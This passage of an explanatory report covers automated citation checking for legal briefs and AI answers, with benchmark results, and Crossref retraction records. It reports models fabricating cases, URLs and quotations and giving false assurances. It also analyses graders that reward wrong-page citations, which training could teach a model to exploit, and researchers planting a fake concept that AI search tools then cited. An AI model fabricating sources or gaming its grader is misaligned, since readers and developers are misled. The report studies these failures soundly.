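| Several matches | The abbreviation is ambiguous, or several cases share a page | 1 H. 150, which matches an Ohio case and a Hawaii case |
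| Too many | The citation comes after the 250th in the request | |

The service does not look up statutes, journal articles or short references such as "id."

Software that searches by citation number can return "found" when the number belongs to a different case, so the user still has to compare the case names. For example, *Varghese* cites *Holliday v. Atlantic Capital* with numbers that belong to *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*.

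Software that compares case names can raise false alarms. LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) describes a trial in which a commercial checker marked a real case as invalid. The document had shortened the defendant's name to "U.S. Dep't of Justice", while the database spelled it out, and the program scored the two names as 71.7% similar. The reviewer preferred getting a few extra alerts to missing a fake case.

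### What an empty result proves

A "not found" result can mean that a chatbot invented the case, that someone mistyped a number, or that the database lacks a real decision. According to the Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs*, typing errors are not uncommon in legal writing. Database gaps are common too. CourtListener lacked about 10% of the citations that Liu and colleagues took from briefs written before ChatGPT existed.

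How much an empty result proves therefore depends on how often people cite invented cases. Suppose CourtListener lacks 10.2% of genuine citations and never finds a match for a fabricated one. With the fabrication rates from the drafting test, 1,000 citations would give these results:

| Fabrication rate | Fabricated and not found | Genuine but not found | Chance that a missing case is fabricated |
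|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (early GPT-3.5) | 250 | 77 | 77% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 66 | 95 | 41% |
| 1.23% (mid-2024 GPT-4o) | 12 | 101 | 11% |

At the lowest rate, about eight out of nine missing cases would be real. A program that labeled every missing case fake would become less accurate as chatbots improved.

Most of CourtListener's gaps involve Westlaw or LEXIS numbers, so a citation to a printed series, such as the one to *Varghese* in the *Federal Reporter*, is much more suspicious when CourtListener has no match for it.

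A more complete database would make an empty search result more informative. CanLII is nearly complete for recent Canadian cases, but Liu, Stammbach and Henderson report in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that it does not let AI agents search its database.

### A test with planted errors

To test how well AI can check citations, Liu and colleagues collected 245 briefs that lawyers had filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021. They took 1,000 short excerpts and planted errors in half of them. They also added 300 statements of what a case had decided that language models had written in an earlier study. They checked these statements against Westlaw and found that only 42 were right.

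The full set has 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 contain one of five errors:

| Error | How it arose | Number | Failed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | The researchers made up a reporter and random numbers, such as 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183 | 158 | Existence |
| Wrong name | They swapped in the name or numbers of another real case | 189 | Identity |
| Wrong pinpoint | They chose an earlier page of the same opinion, such as 511 instead of 514 | 177 | Wording or support |
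| Misquotation | They replaced one or two quoted words with synonyms | 167 | Wording |
| Misrepresentation | They changed the stated holding, or a language model had misstated it | 416 | Support |

A fabricated citation is easier to catch if it names a reporter that doesn't exist. No reporter is called "Cal. Rptr. 4th", so a program can reject a citation to it without searching for the case. ChatGPT invented *Varghese* but cited it to a real reporter, so a lookup could return "not found", the same result as for a real case missing from the database.

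### How an agent checks a citation

The researchers turned five language models into agents that could decide each step based on the results of earlier ones. An agent could look up a citation, search CourtListener or the web, open an opinion and search within it. After each step, it updated a written record of every citation, quotation and stated holding in the excerpt, marking each one as correct, hallucinated or pending. The researchers had also tried an agent without this record, but it lost track of its decisions during long checks.

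One brief attributed the phrases "swallow the final judgment rule" and "institutional costs" to *Mohawk*, 130 S. Ct. at 608–09. GPT-5 checked them as follows:

1. It looked up 130 S. Ct. 608 and found nothing, apparently because the case begins on an earlier page.
2. It tried page 599, found *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* and marked the case as real.
3. It opened CourtListener's copy of the opinion, which it used to confirm both phrases. The copy had no page numbers, so the pinpoint stayed pending.
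4. At step 28 it searched the web. One result gave page 608 for "institutional costs" but page 605 for "swallow".
5. It reached the limit of 30 steps with the pinpoint still pending, and did not flag it.

The web result suggested that one phrase might come from a page outside the cited range, but the agent had only two steps left to check.

The excerpts also included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener lacked. Some models treated the empty result as proof that the case was fake:

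| Agent | Genuine missing citations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 40.9% |
| GPT-5 | 25.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 10.9% |

GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 citations from other sources and left 33 undecided. For *Walters v. Benedict College*, which had only a Westlaw number, it found a federal court document citing the case with the same number. This was good evidence that the case existed, since the brief was written before ChatGPT. Such evidence would be weaker now because court documents also discuss invented cases.

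### Finding more errors or raising fewer false alarms

Researchers often combine recall (here, the share of errors caught) and precision (the share of flags that are right) into a single F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score falls closer to the lower of precision and recall than their ordinary average does, so a checker can't get a high score by flagging everything. GPT-5 had 40.8% precision and 84.4% recall, which average 62.6%, but its F1 score was 55.0%.

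These are the results on the 390 excerpts that the researchers set aside for testing:

| Agent | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 without searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | 65.0% | 40.0% | 37.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21.1% | 55.1% | 30.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 66.9% | 27.0% | 32.0% |
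| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 41.1% | 18.6% | 20.7% |

The researchers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, to CourtListener. Other Claude users can do the same through a free connector, which O'Diah (2026) announced in May in *CourtListener is now available inside Claude*.

The two best agents suit different users. For every 100 errors, GPT-5 would catch about 84 and wrongly flag about 120 other passages, while Claude Code would catch 63 and wrongly flag 20. A lawyer checking their own brief might prefer GPT-5, since an unneeded lookup is far less serious than a sanction, while a court clerk with hundreds of filings to screen might prefer Claude Code because it raises fewer false alarms.

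Searching raised recall for all five models tested both with and without it. But it lowered the F1 scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-8B, because they also produced more false alarms.

Long briefs would be harder to check than these excerpts, which had a median of two citations each. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, or more than four per citation. It reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of the excerpts and often repeated a lookup that had already failed. The longest brief in the collection has more than 1,000 citations, which would take GPT-5 over 4,000 steps at the same pace.

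GPT-5 also caught more than ten mistakes by the lawyers who wrote the original briefs. One had cited volume 216 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, for a case in volume 276. The researchers found these mistakes by reviewing GPT-5's flags and added the clear ones to the answer key, which may have helped GPT-5's score more than the others'.

### Which errors the agents missed

The overall scores hide large differences between types of error. This table gives the share of each type that three of the agents caught:

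| Error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Wrong name | 100% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 78.6% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresentation | 83.2% | 60.3% | 66.4% |
| Wrong pinpoint | 52.8% | 18.9% | 3.6% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation is the hardest error to detect across all systems, but their figures show lower recall on wrong pinpoints (citations to the wrong page) for five of the six agents. The exception, Qwen3.6-27B, caught about half of the errors of each type. Misrepresentation may still be the more serious problem, since it takes legal judgement to recognise and can change the outcome of a case. A wrong pinpoint wastes the reader's time, but the opinion may support the claim on another page.

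The researchers attribute the weak pinpoint results to page numbers missing from free databases, but that can't be the whole explanation. About a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text, yet GPT-5 missed almost half of the wrong pinpoints and Claude Code missed nearly all of them. These rates are imprecise because the test had only about 50 wrong pinpoints, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

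### The right case and the wrong page

Verma avoided the problem of missing page numbers by giving each model the text of the cited page and asking whether it supported the claim. The test covered thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort. Verma took real citations from court opinions and briefs, then changed the case or only the page. The models caught these shares of the altered citations:

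| Change | Court opinions | Briefs |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated case | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Another case cited in the same opinion | 74–93% | not tested |
| Another page of the same case | 37–61% | 52–83% |

Models could therefore spot a page about the wrong subject, but they often accepted a page about the right subject that didn't support the claim. They may have done better on briefs because briefs make narrower claims, though Verma did not test this.

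One court opinion quoted the phrase "statements must be analyzed in context" from page 364 of a case about Donald Trump's casinos. Verma changed the page number in the citation to 371, a page that describes competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the altered citation. It wrote that the case "explicitly says" a court must consider a statement in context, and supplied a quotation that does not appear on page 371.

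GPT-5 gave a similar false assurance for about two-thirds of the errors it missed. A lawyer who read only the explanation would have no reason to doubt it. In 92% of the missed cases where the original passage contained a quotation, the quoted words did not appear on the wrong page.

An ordinary text search could have caught most of those. It would need to allow for the brackets and ellipses lawyers use to shorten quotations, and it would not help with paraphrases. But if the quoted words are missing, a program can report that without using a language model.

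Verma instead told the models to check that any quoted words were on the page, and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic. On court opinions, Gemini 2.5 Flash then caught 77.9% of the wrong pages, up from 59.2%, but it also flagged 36.4% of the correct citations, up from 11.9%. All the models flagged more of both the wrong and the correct citations, although the increase in correct citations flagged was small for some.

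Newer and larger models did not always do better. GPT-5.4 caught 48.5% of the wrong pages in court opinions, fewer than the older GPT-5, although high reasoning effort raised its score to 59.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 caught the fewest, at 36.5%, but also had the fewest false alarms.

The true rates may be somewhat higher. Three legal analysts reviewed a sample of the citations and agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time. Courts sometimes repeat a point on several pages, so a "wrong" page could still support the claim. A model that accepted such a page would be right.

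### A brief with 100 citations

Because most citations in a real document are sound, a checker with a fairly low false positive rate can still raise more false alarms than it catches errors. On court opinions, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 56.3% of the errors (its recall) and wrongly flagged 11.0% of the sound citations (its false positive rate). At those rates, if a document had 100 citations and five gave the wrong page, it would catch about three of the five errors and wrongly flag about ten of the 95 sound citations.

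Other models would divide the work differently:

| Model | Errors caught, out of 5 | Sound citations flagged, out of 95 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.8 | 10.5 | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | 3.0 | 12.4 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 3.0 | 33.2 | 8% |

A lawyer using Gemini 3.1 Pro would open the 13 cases it flagged and find about three errors. If they opened 13 at random, they would probably find one or none, so the flags are useful for deciding what to check first. But two errors would remain among the 87 citations without a flag, and the lawyer would have no way to tell which ones.

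Gemini would do better at its rates for briefs, catching about four of the five errors and raising eleven false alarms. This estimate is less certain because Verma tested far fewer briefs than court opinions.

Liu and colleagues suggest that courts could screen documents automatically at or before filing. At these error rates, a court should treat a flag as a reason to look at the case. Rejecting every flagged filing would turn away many people whose citations were sound, and self-represented litigants would find it hardest to prove the software wrong.

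### Claims compared with the whole opinion

Models did much better in a test that gave them the entire opinion and ignored page numbers. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) generated 3,396 short claims from 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court. The claims were written like the notes that lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense". The opinion supported a quarter of the claims and contradicted half, and the rest added something it did not mention.

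Six of the seven models put at least 90% of the claims in the right group. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 97%, but it may have had an advantage because the researchers had used it to collect example notes from real briefs and apparently also to write the test claims. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 95% and GLM-4.7 scored 94%. Llama 3.3 70B scored lowest, with 81%.

The models were worse at detecting missing support than contradictions. Overall, they accepted 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, but 15.4% of the claims that the opinion did not address. Llama accepted almost half of the unaddressed claims. The hardest type of claim mentioned a plausible earlier case that the opinion never cited.

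Demir's later multiple-choice test found a similar weakness in newer models.

Some of the "unsupported" labels are debatable. One claim described a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", but the opinion gave only the section number of the traffic law. Most of the models accepted the claim, and Demir and Canbaz counted this as an error because the models had relied on outside knowledge. A lawyer who looked up the section would probably accept the description too.

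The models often made different mistakes. For 290 claims, at least three of the seven models were wrong, but all seven were wrong on only eight. A checker could therefore run several models and send any claim they disagree on to a person, although each extra model would add more false alarms.

This test is closer to checking a lawyer's summary of a case than to checking a whole citation. The claims had no page numbers, so a model could score 97% and still accept a citation to the wrong page. The test also left out direct quotations.

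### No test of standing

Only one of the five checks was missing from all three tests:

| Check | Liu and colleagues | Verma | Demir and Canbaz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Yes | No | No |
| Identity | Yes | No | No |
| Wording | Yes | Partly, through quotations on the wrong page | No |
| Support | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Standing | No | No | No |

An agent that did well on all three could still approve a brief that cited *Quill* as current law on sales tax. Liu and colleagues note that CourtListener does not show whether a case is still good law.

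Verma ran a small test with cases that another opinion had distinguished or criticised, but the models only had to decide whether each citation supported the claim. Verma suggests that false citations to such cases may be harder to detect than wrong pages, but recall was higher for them. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 91% of the false citations to distinguished cases and 81% of those to criticised ones, compared with 56% of the wrong pages in court opinions. Some other models wrongly flagged many of the sound citations, and each set had fewer than 40 examples.

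*CaseFacts* comes closer to testing whether a decision is still good law, because a model has to label each of its 6,294 legal claims as supported, refuted or overruled. Models were less accurate when they searched the open web than when they answered from memory, because the searches returned unreliable material and cases that did not settle the question. An agent that searched the open web for later decisions could easily pick up outdated law.

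A complete checker needs a citator, because without one someone still has to look up each case separately to find out whether a later court has overruled it. Filevine released its AI citator together with a tool for detecting fabricated citations, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes on Shepards and KeyCite with Its Own AI Case Law* (2026).

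## General-purpose AI systems that cite web pages

A program that checks a court filing can look up each citation in a collection of decisions. ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above Google's search results) cite pages from anywhere on the web, and no collection holds all of those pages. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) note in *Does the Citation Matter?* that Google has 2.5 billion monthly users and that people rarely check an overview against its sources.

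### How an answer gets its links

The crudest method is to let the model write a web address from memory. The address can be false, as ChatGPT's citation to *Varghese* was. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that 13 models invented between 14% and 95% of the scholarly references they wrote.

Alternatively, the software can search first, as legal research assistants do, and give the model numbered passages. The model puts a passage's number after each statement, and the software turns the number into a link. Since the model never writes a web address, it can't invent one, though it can still cite the wrong passage.

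A system can also write the answer first and then search for pages consistent with it. The links will usually work, and the pages may well support the answer, but the system did not use them to write it.

Companies rarely explain which method a product uses, and one product may combine several. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied more than 170,000 conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They found that up to about 5% of the web addresses in the answers had not come from the search results.

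### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers usually score citations by recall and precision. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Both measure the citations in an answer, whereas a citation checker's recall and precision measure how well it catches errors.

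Here is an invented answer about a museum:

| Statement | Cited pages | What the pages contain |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1902 | A | A gives the date |
| It closes on Mondays | A and B | A gives the closing day, B doesn't mention it |
| Children and pensioners enter free | C | C mentions only children |
| It owns the country's oldest clock | None | |

The citations fully support two of the four statements, so recall is 50%. Of the four citations, the two to page A support their statements, the one to page B doesn't, and the one to page C supports half of its statement. Precision is therefore 50% if only full support counts and 75% if partial support is enough.

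If the developer deleted the links to B and C, precision would rise to 100%, but the reader would have no better evidence. Recall would stay at 50% if uncited statements still counted. If recall counted only cited statements, it would rise from two out of three to two out of two. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) therefore divides by every material claim in an answer, so that a system can't raise its score by citing less.

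Neither measure shows whether the answer is true. Page A may have the wrong date.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) traces research on AI citations to Hannah Rashkin and colleagues, who defined the Attributable to Identified Sources standard for judging whether readers can verify a generated statement against its source. In 2023, Tianyu Gao and colleagues released ALCE, a benchmark for answers with citations, and found that even the best models lacked complete citation support half the time. The same year, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang audited AI search engines and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences.

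### Addresses that may never have existed

Before anyone can judge support, the cited page has to exist. Rao and colleagues collected the addresses that ten models had cited in answers to a set of 100 research questions. A program requested each page. If the request failed, the program looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. The researchers called a dead address "stale" if the archive had a copy and "hallucinated" if it had none. These are five of the ten models:

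| Model | Dead addresses | Stale | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI's research agent | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

A search engine with an old index will sometimes return a page that has since gone offline, so a few stale addresses suggest that a model did search. GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models cited no stale addresses. Rao and colleagues think these models may have written addresses that didn't come from their search results, though each sample had only about 300 to 400 addresses.

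Like CourtListener, the archive has gaps. Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as lower bounds, but a real page that vanished before anyone archived it would count as hallucinated and raise the rates. Amani and colleagues applied the same categories to newer conversations and found that only 1% to 2% of cited addresses were hallucinated. The users in those conversations asked everyday questions, so better models may not explain the whole difference.

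Dead links are also fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line program called urlhealth, which a model can use to test its links before it finishes an answer. On 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the program, 7.5% of links from GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, were still dead because it kept proposing addresses the program had already flagged. The program could not determine whether 10% to 20% of addresses worked, often because a site had a paywall or blocked automated visitors.

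### Real pages that don't support the answer

A parent asked Google whether to call a doctor about a child's head bump. The AI Overview included advice to keep the child awake, but that advice wasn't in any of the pages it cited.

This was one of 3,611 health questions that Agnoli and colleagues sent to Google in September 2026. They used a classifier, a small model trained for this task, to compare each cited statement with the pages it linked to. It classified 47.1% of the statements as supported. On a sample of 100 statements, the classifier had marked fewer as supported than human readers did. Correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7%, with a margin of error from about 45% to 69%.

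That figure leaves out factual claims that had no link, which made up another 20.8% of everything in the overviews. If those counted as unsupported, recall would be about 40%. Google also showed an overview without any sources for 17.6% of high-risk questions, compared with 6.4% of low-risk ones.

Other researchers have reported much better results for the same product. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, described an analysis in which one claim in nine lacked support. Agnoli and colleagues compare their result with an 11% rate, probably from the same analysis, and note that its questions were simpler and not medical. That analysis also used a different checker.

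The choice of checker can change the result a great deal. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes a checker adjusted to catch 90% of a set of easy errors, which were made by pairing a claim with the wrong passage from the same paper. At that setting, it caught only 37% of the claims that people had marked as unsupported in another collection. In the same study, showing a checker only the beginning of each passage made unsupported citations look several times more common than they were.

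*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by the European Broadcasting Union and 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. Journalists checked how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The German broadcaster DW, which took part, reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem and 31% had serious problems with their sources. These are shares of whole answers, and a long answer could fail because of one bad citation, so they can't be compared directly with the rates for single statements.

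### Long reports from research agents

A research agent searches many times and then writes a long report. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine search tools and research agents. They checked every statement in each answer against every source, recording whether the statement cited the source and whether the source supported the statement. A citation was accurate if the cited source supported the statement.

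In the worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate. The second grid marks ten cases where a listed source supports a statement, so in six of them the statement didn't cite that source. The real systems often made this mistake too, citing an irrelevant page when they had already found a better one.

| Research agent | Relevant statements that no listed source supported | Accurate citations |
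|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| YouChat | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity | 97.5% | 58.0% |

Perplexity's two figures are hard to reconcile. Its average report had about 30 statements, only about seven of them relevant to the question, and roughly six citations. If 58% of those citations were accurate, they supported three or four statements, yet according to the first column, almost none of the relevant statements had support. Most of the accurate citations would have to support introductions and other remarks that the researchers classed as irrelevant. The exact percentages deserve little weight because a language model judged support in this study, and it agreed only moderately with human readers.

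Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three open-source research agents to find where citations go wrong. In these agents, some models search and take notes, and another, the orchestrator, writes the final report. Models that summarised one page at a time made mistakes in fewer than 15% of their sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a model that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%.

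Of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, 84.7% began with the orchestrator. In about 31% of these, its notes did not support what it wrote. The rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source or using a note that had none. Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator to avoid notes without sources and gave it passages from the original pages instead of rewritten notes. These changes raised citation recall by 5%. English judges expect similar care from lawyers who use other people's research.

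### Support and actual reliance

A web page can support a statement without having influenced it. For example, a model might draw on its training to state that a museum opened in 1902, then cite a page that happens to agree. The citation is sound, but it doesn't show where the answer came from.

Agnoli and colleagues found signs that this happens in AI Overviews. They scored each overview against a list of points that doctors had written for that question. The scores for accuracy and completeness had no relation to how well the citations supported the text, although the researchers did find a weak relation on shorter questions. Overviews without sources did about as well as those with sources, earning 40.4% of the available points compared with 39.2%. Google's model may rely mostly on its training, or the system may look for matching pages after it has written the answer. The pages may also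 have been out of date, which would weaken the link between support and accuracy. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

Amani and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Depending on the platform, between 14% and 53% of the claims were supported only by pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite. The models may have used those pages without crediting them, or they may have drawn the facts from their training.

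A developer can test whether a model relied on a cited page by altering the page. If a museum's page gives the date as 1902, the developer gives the model a copy with the date changed to 1912 and asks the question again. If the answer still gives 1902, the model didn't take the date from that page.

Courts don't apply any such test to lawyers. A lawyer may settle on an argument and then look for a case to support it, and the judge checks only whether the case supports it. A binding decision gives the court a reason to rule a certain way, however the lawyer found it. Steven Schwartz settled on his argument before looking for cases in *Mata*, but Castel sanctioned him for other reasons.

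Lawyers can safely start from a conclusion and look for cases that support it, partly because the opponent has every reason to find cases against it, and lawyers must disclose directly adverse authority that they know about. An assistant that searches for pages to support a finished answer has no opponent looking for pages that contradict it. If 2% of the pages about a subject repeat a false claim, ten pages chosen at random would include at least one of them only about 18% of the time, but a search for the claim's own words would probably put one near the top of the results.

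Courts care what a judge relied on, which is why the appeal court reversed the ruling in *H. C. v. Contreras* even though sound law might have led to the same result. People who ask an assistant a medical question usually want a conclusion, so its answer is more like a ruling than a lawyer's argument. A developer who knows what each answer relied on can also find the answers that depended on a page that turned out to be wrong.

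### Training models to cite well

Developers can train models to cite sources that support their answers. In 2022 Jacob Menick and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model called GopherCite to back its answers with word-for-word quotations from web pages. People judged whether the quotations supported the answers. The researchers then trained the model on those judgements using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that score well.

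A research report can have dozens of citations, too many for people to grade during training, so developers now use language models as graders. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training research agents with reinforcement learning, includes a grader that splits a claim into separate facts and compares them with the cited pages. It gives two points if the pages support every fact and qualification, one if they support only some, and none otherwise. The answer in the museum example would lose a point over the free entry for pensioners.

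The first layer of the grader in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) passes any citation to a retrieved page on the right subject, even if the claim goes well beyond what the page contains. That layer would accept *Malcolm* as a citation for the claim that federal courts may not try asbestos cases together. Later layers handle such errors, so a model trained on the first layer alone would learn only to find pages on the right subject.

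Later layers can make the same mistake, as the models that Verma tested did with wrong pages from the right case. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 63.5% of those pages in court opinions and 95.9% of the sound citations. If a developer used a grader with those rates, and gave one point for an accepted citation, took one away for a rejected citation and gave nothing for no citation, the average rewards would be:

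| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Cites a page that supports the claim | 0.92 |
| Cites a wrong page on the right subject | 0.27 |
| Cites nothing | 0 |

A model that couldn't find the right page would still gain by citing a wrong one. Deducting two points for a rejected citation would turn that gain of 0.27 into a small loss, just as a court can make up for a low chance of detection with a bigger fine.

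But this works only while the grader's mistakes are unpredictable. Training reinforces whatever the grader accepts, so the model would gradually learn which kinds of wrong page it accepts, and the acceptance rate would rise above 63.5%. No penalty can discourage an error that the grader always accepts. A lawyer can't rely on a bad citation being missed repeatedly, because the next opponent or judge may read the case more carefully.

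Training has some advantages over sanctions. It can change a model's behavior without depending on any understanding of the risk, and it can correct thousands of practice answers before the model is released. After release, though, a bad citation affects the model only if somebody notices it and the developer uses it in further training.

A reward for supported citations also does not encourage a model to mention pages that contradict its claims. To reward it for doing so, the grader would have to search for contrary evidence itself, as an opposing lawyer does.

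### Pages that change or disappear

Web pages are much less stable than published court opinions. Jonathan Zittrain and colleagues reported in 2014 that more than 70% of the web addresses in the *Harvard Law Review* no longer worked. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that a quarter of the web pages from 2013 to 2023 had disappeared. Rao and colleagues cite both figures.

A changed page is harder to notice than a missing one. If the museum starts closing on Tuesdays and updates its website, an answer that was correct in May will be wrong in June. The link still works, so a program like urlhealth would report no problem. A reader who opens it can't tell whether the assistant misread the page or the museum edited it later.

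The assistant could save a dated copy of every page it cites to show what the page contained at the time. The reader would still need the live page to check whether the information has changed. An English rule addresses a smaller version of this problem by requiring lawyers to use the official transcript once it exists.

### A web without courts

Anyone can publish a web page about something made up. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers invented a concept and posted about it on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools were citing it within a week, although the tools did not pick up most of the other topics the researchers tried. A citation to such a post can pass the checks for existence, identity, wording and support, because the page is real and contains exactly what the answer attributes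 to it. *Varghese* failed the existence check because only courts can add decisions to the law, and its author had no way to put it into the *Federal Reporter*.

The web also has nothing like a hierarchy of courts to show which page should prevail. Search engines rank pages, but their rankings differ. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube supplied more results to ChatGPT and Grok than any other sites, while neither appeared in Claude's results. The assistants tended to cite pages from sites ranked higher than those in the search results as a whole. The researchers call these sites more authoritative, but the ranking they used measures popularity. Even Google's overviews cited only 44.4% of its top five ordinary results for the same health question. They used more commercial publishers, such as WebMD, and fewer government and academic sites. Their sources scored lower on four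 of six quality measures, though the differences were small.

The check for standing is the hardest to apply to web pages. Shepard's depended on judges to name the cases they rejected. Someone who refutes a false story online may describe it in their own words and link to none of the pages that repeat it. The refutation also has no authority to overrule those pages, so even if an index included it, the people who built the index would still have to decide which side to believe.

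An AI assistant may not use a correction even after it has been published. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims that were spreading online. Some gave misinformation before Full Fact had written about the claims, and some still did afterwards.

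## Scientific references and retraction notices

Scientific publishing is more orderly than the open web. Most journal articles have a permanent identifier, and when a journal retracts (withdraws) an article because of error or misconduct, it publishes a notice. But unlike a legal brief, a scientific paper has no opposing lawyer looking for bad references and no judge who has to rule on them.

### An index borrowed from lawyers

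In 1953 the press reported a conference speaker's warning that people would drown in a flood of papers. After the story reached William Adair, the retired head of Shepard's Citations, he wrote to the organisers. *Citation Indexing Revisited* (Small, 2018) says Adair had thought since the 1920s that scientists and engineers could use an index like the one lawyers had. Eugene Garfield, who had organised the conference, went to a public library in Baltimore to look at Shepard's and asked Adair to write an article about the idea.

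Adair (1955) argued in *Citation Indexes for Scientific Literature* that a subject index shows only where its compiler thought a topic belonged, while a citation index shows which works authors chose to cite. He foresaw two difficulties: there were a great many scientific articles, and they had no standard references like the volume and page of a case reporter.

Garfield (1955) published his own plan the same year in *Citation Indexes for Science*. He proposed giving each article a two-part number, one part for the journal and one for the article, and listing the later articles that cited it under that number. His main aim was to stop scientists from citing "fraudulent, incomplete, or obsolete data" because they had missed the criticism of it. As a trial, he searched more than 500 articles in one journal for references to a well-known paper on stress by Hans Selye. He found 23, though in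 several cases the text never mentioned Selye's paper.

Garfield copied the forward index from Shepard's but left out the treatment labels. The letters in his sample entry showed only whether each citing item was a review, an abstract or an original article, so an item that refuted Selye would have looked the same as one that relied on him. In 1959 he considered marking citations as confirming or refuting, but Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist who supported the project, urged him to record only which article cited which.

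The Science Citation Index came out in 1964 without such labels. Small thinks adding them would probably have ended the project because, as with the early Shepard's, clerks could copy references but only trained staff could classify them.

### Looking up an article and its retraction

Garfield also hoped that journals would number their articles and that authors would include the numbers in their references. Both now happen with the digital object identifier (DOI), a code that a publisher assigns to an article and registers with an agency such as the non-profit Crossref. The DOI stays the same if the article moves to another website. Crossref had about 150 million DOI records, which anyone can search for free (Crossref, 2023). Its members now add about 37,000 a day, more than the number of court cases Shepard's covered each year when Garfield was writing.

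A program can check whether a cited work exists by requesting the record for its DOI, and whether the record is for the same work by comparing its title and authors with those in the reference. If a reference has no DOI, failing to find a record is weaker evidence that the work doesn't exist, because some books, reports and small journals have no DOIs.

The same record can also show that an article has been retracted. A publisher that retracts an article registers the notice with the article's DOI. Crossref's *Registering updates* explains that the system then adds a link to the notice to the original article's record, so a program that looks up the article also finds the retraction. The notice names the article it withdraws, so no editor has to interpret it the way legal editors interpret a judge's remarks.

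The system works only if publishers register their notices, and many did not. In September 2023, publishers had registered about 14,000 retractions, while Retraction Watch, a blog whose staff collect retractions themselves, had 43,000 in its database. Crossref bought that database for $175,000, agreed to pay at least $120,000 a year for its upkeep, and made it public. The two lists together contained about 50,000 retractions, so only about 7,000 were on both. Retraction Watch had missed about half of the retractions that publishers had registered, and publishers had not registered about 36,000 of those that Retraction Watch had found.

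Retraction records still contain some errors. In May and June 2026, users of Crossref's forum reported that one publisher had retracted articles without updating their records, and asked whether another had wrongly marked 18 articles as retracted.

Even a perfect list of retractions would cover only part of checking whether a paper can still be relied on. A court that rejects a precedent may have the power to overrule it, but a scientist who disproves a paper can't retract it. Only the journal can, and it may have no reason to retract an honest result that later turned out to be wrong.

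### Citing retracted papers as sound

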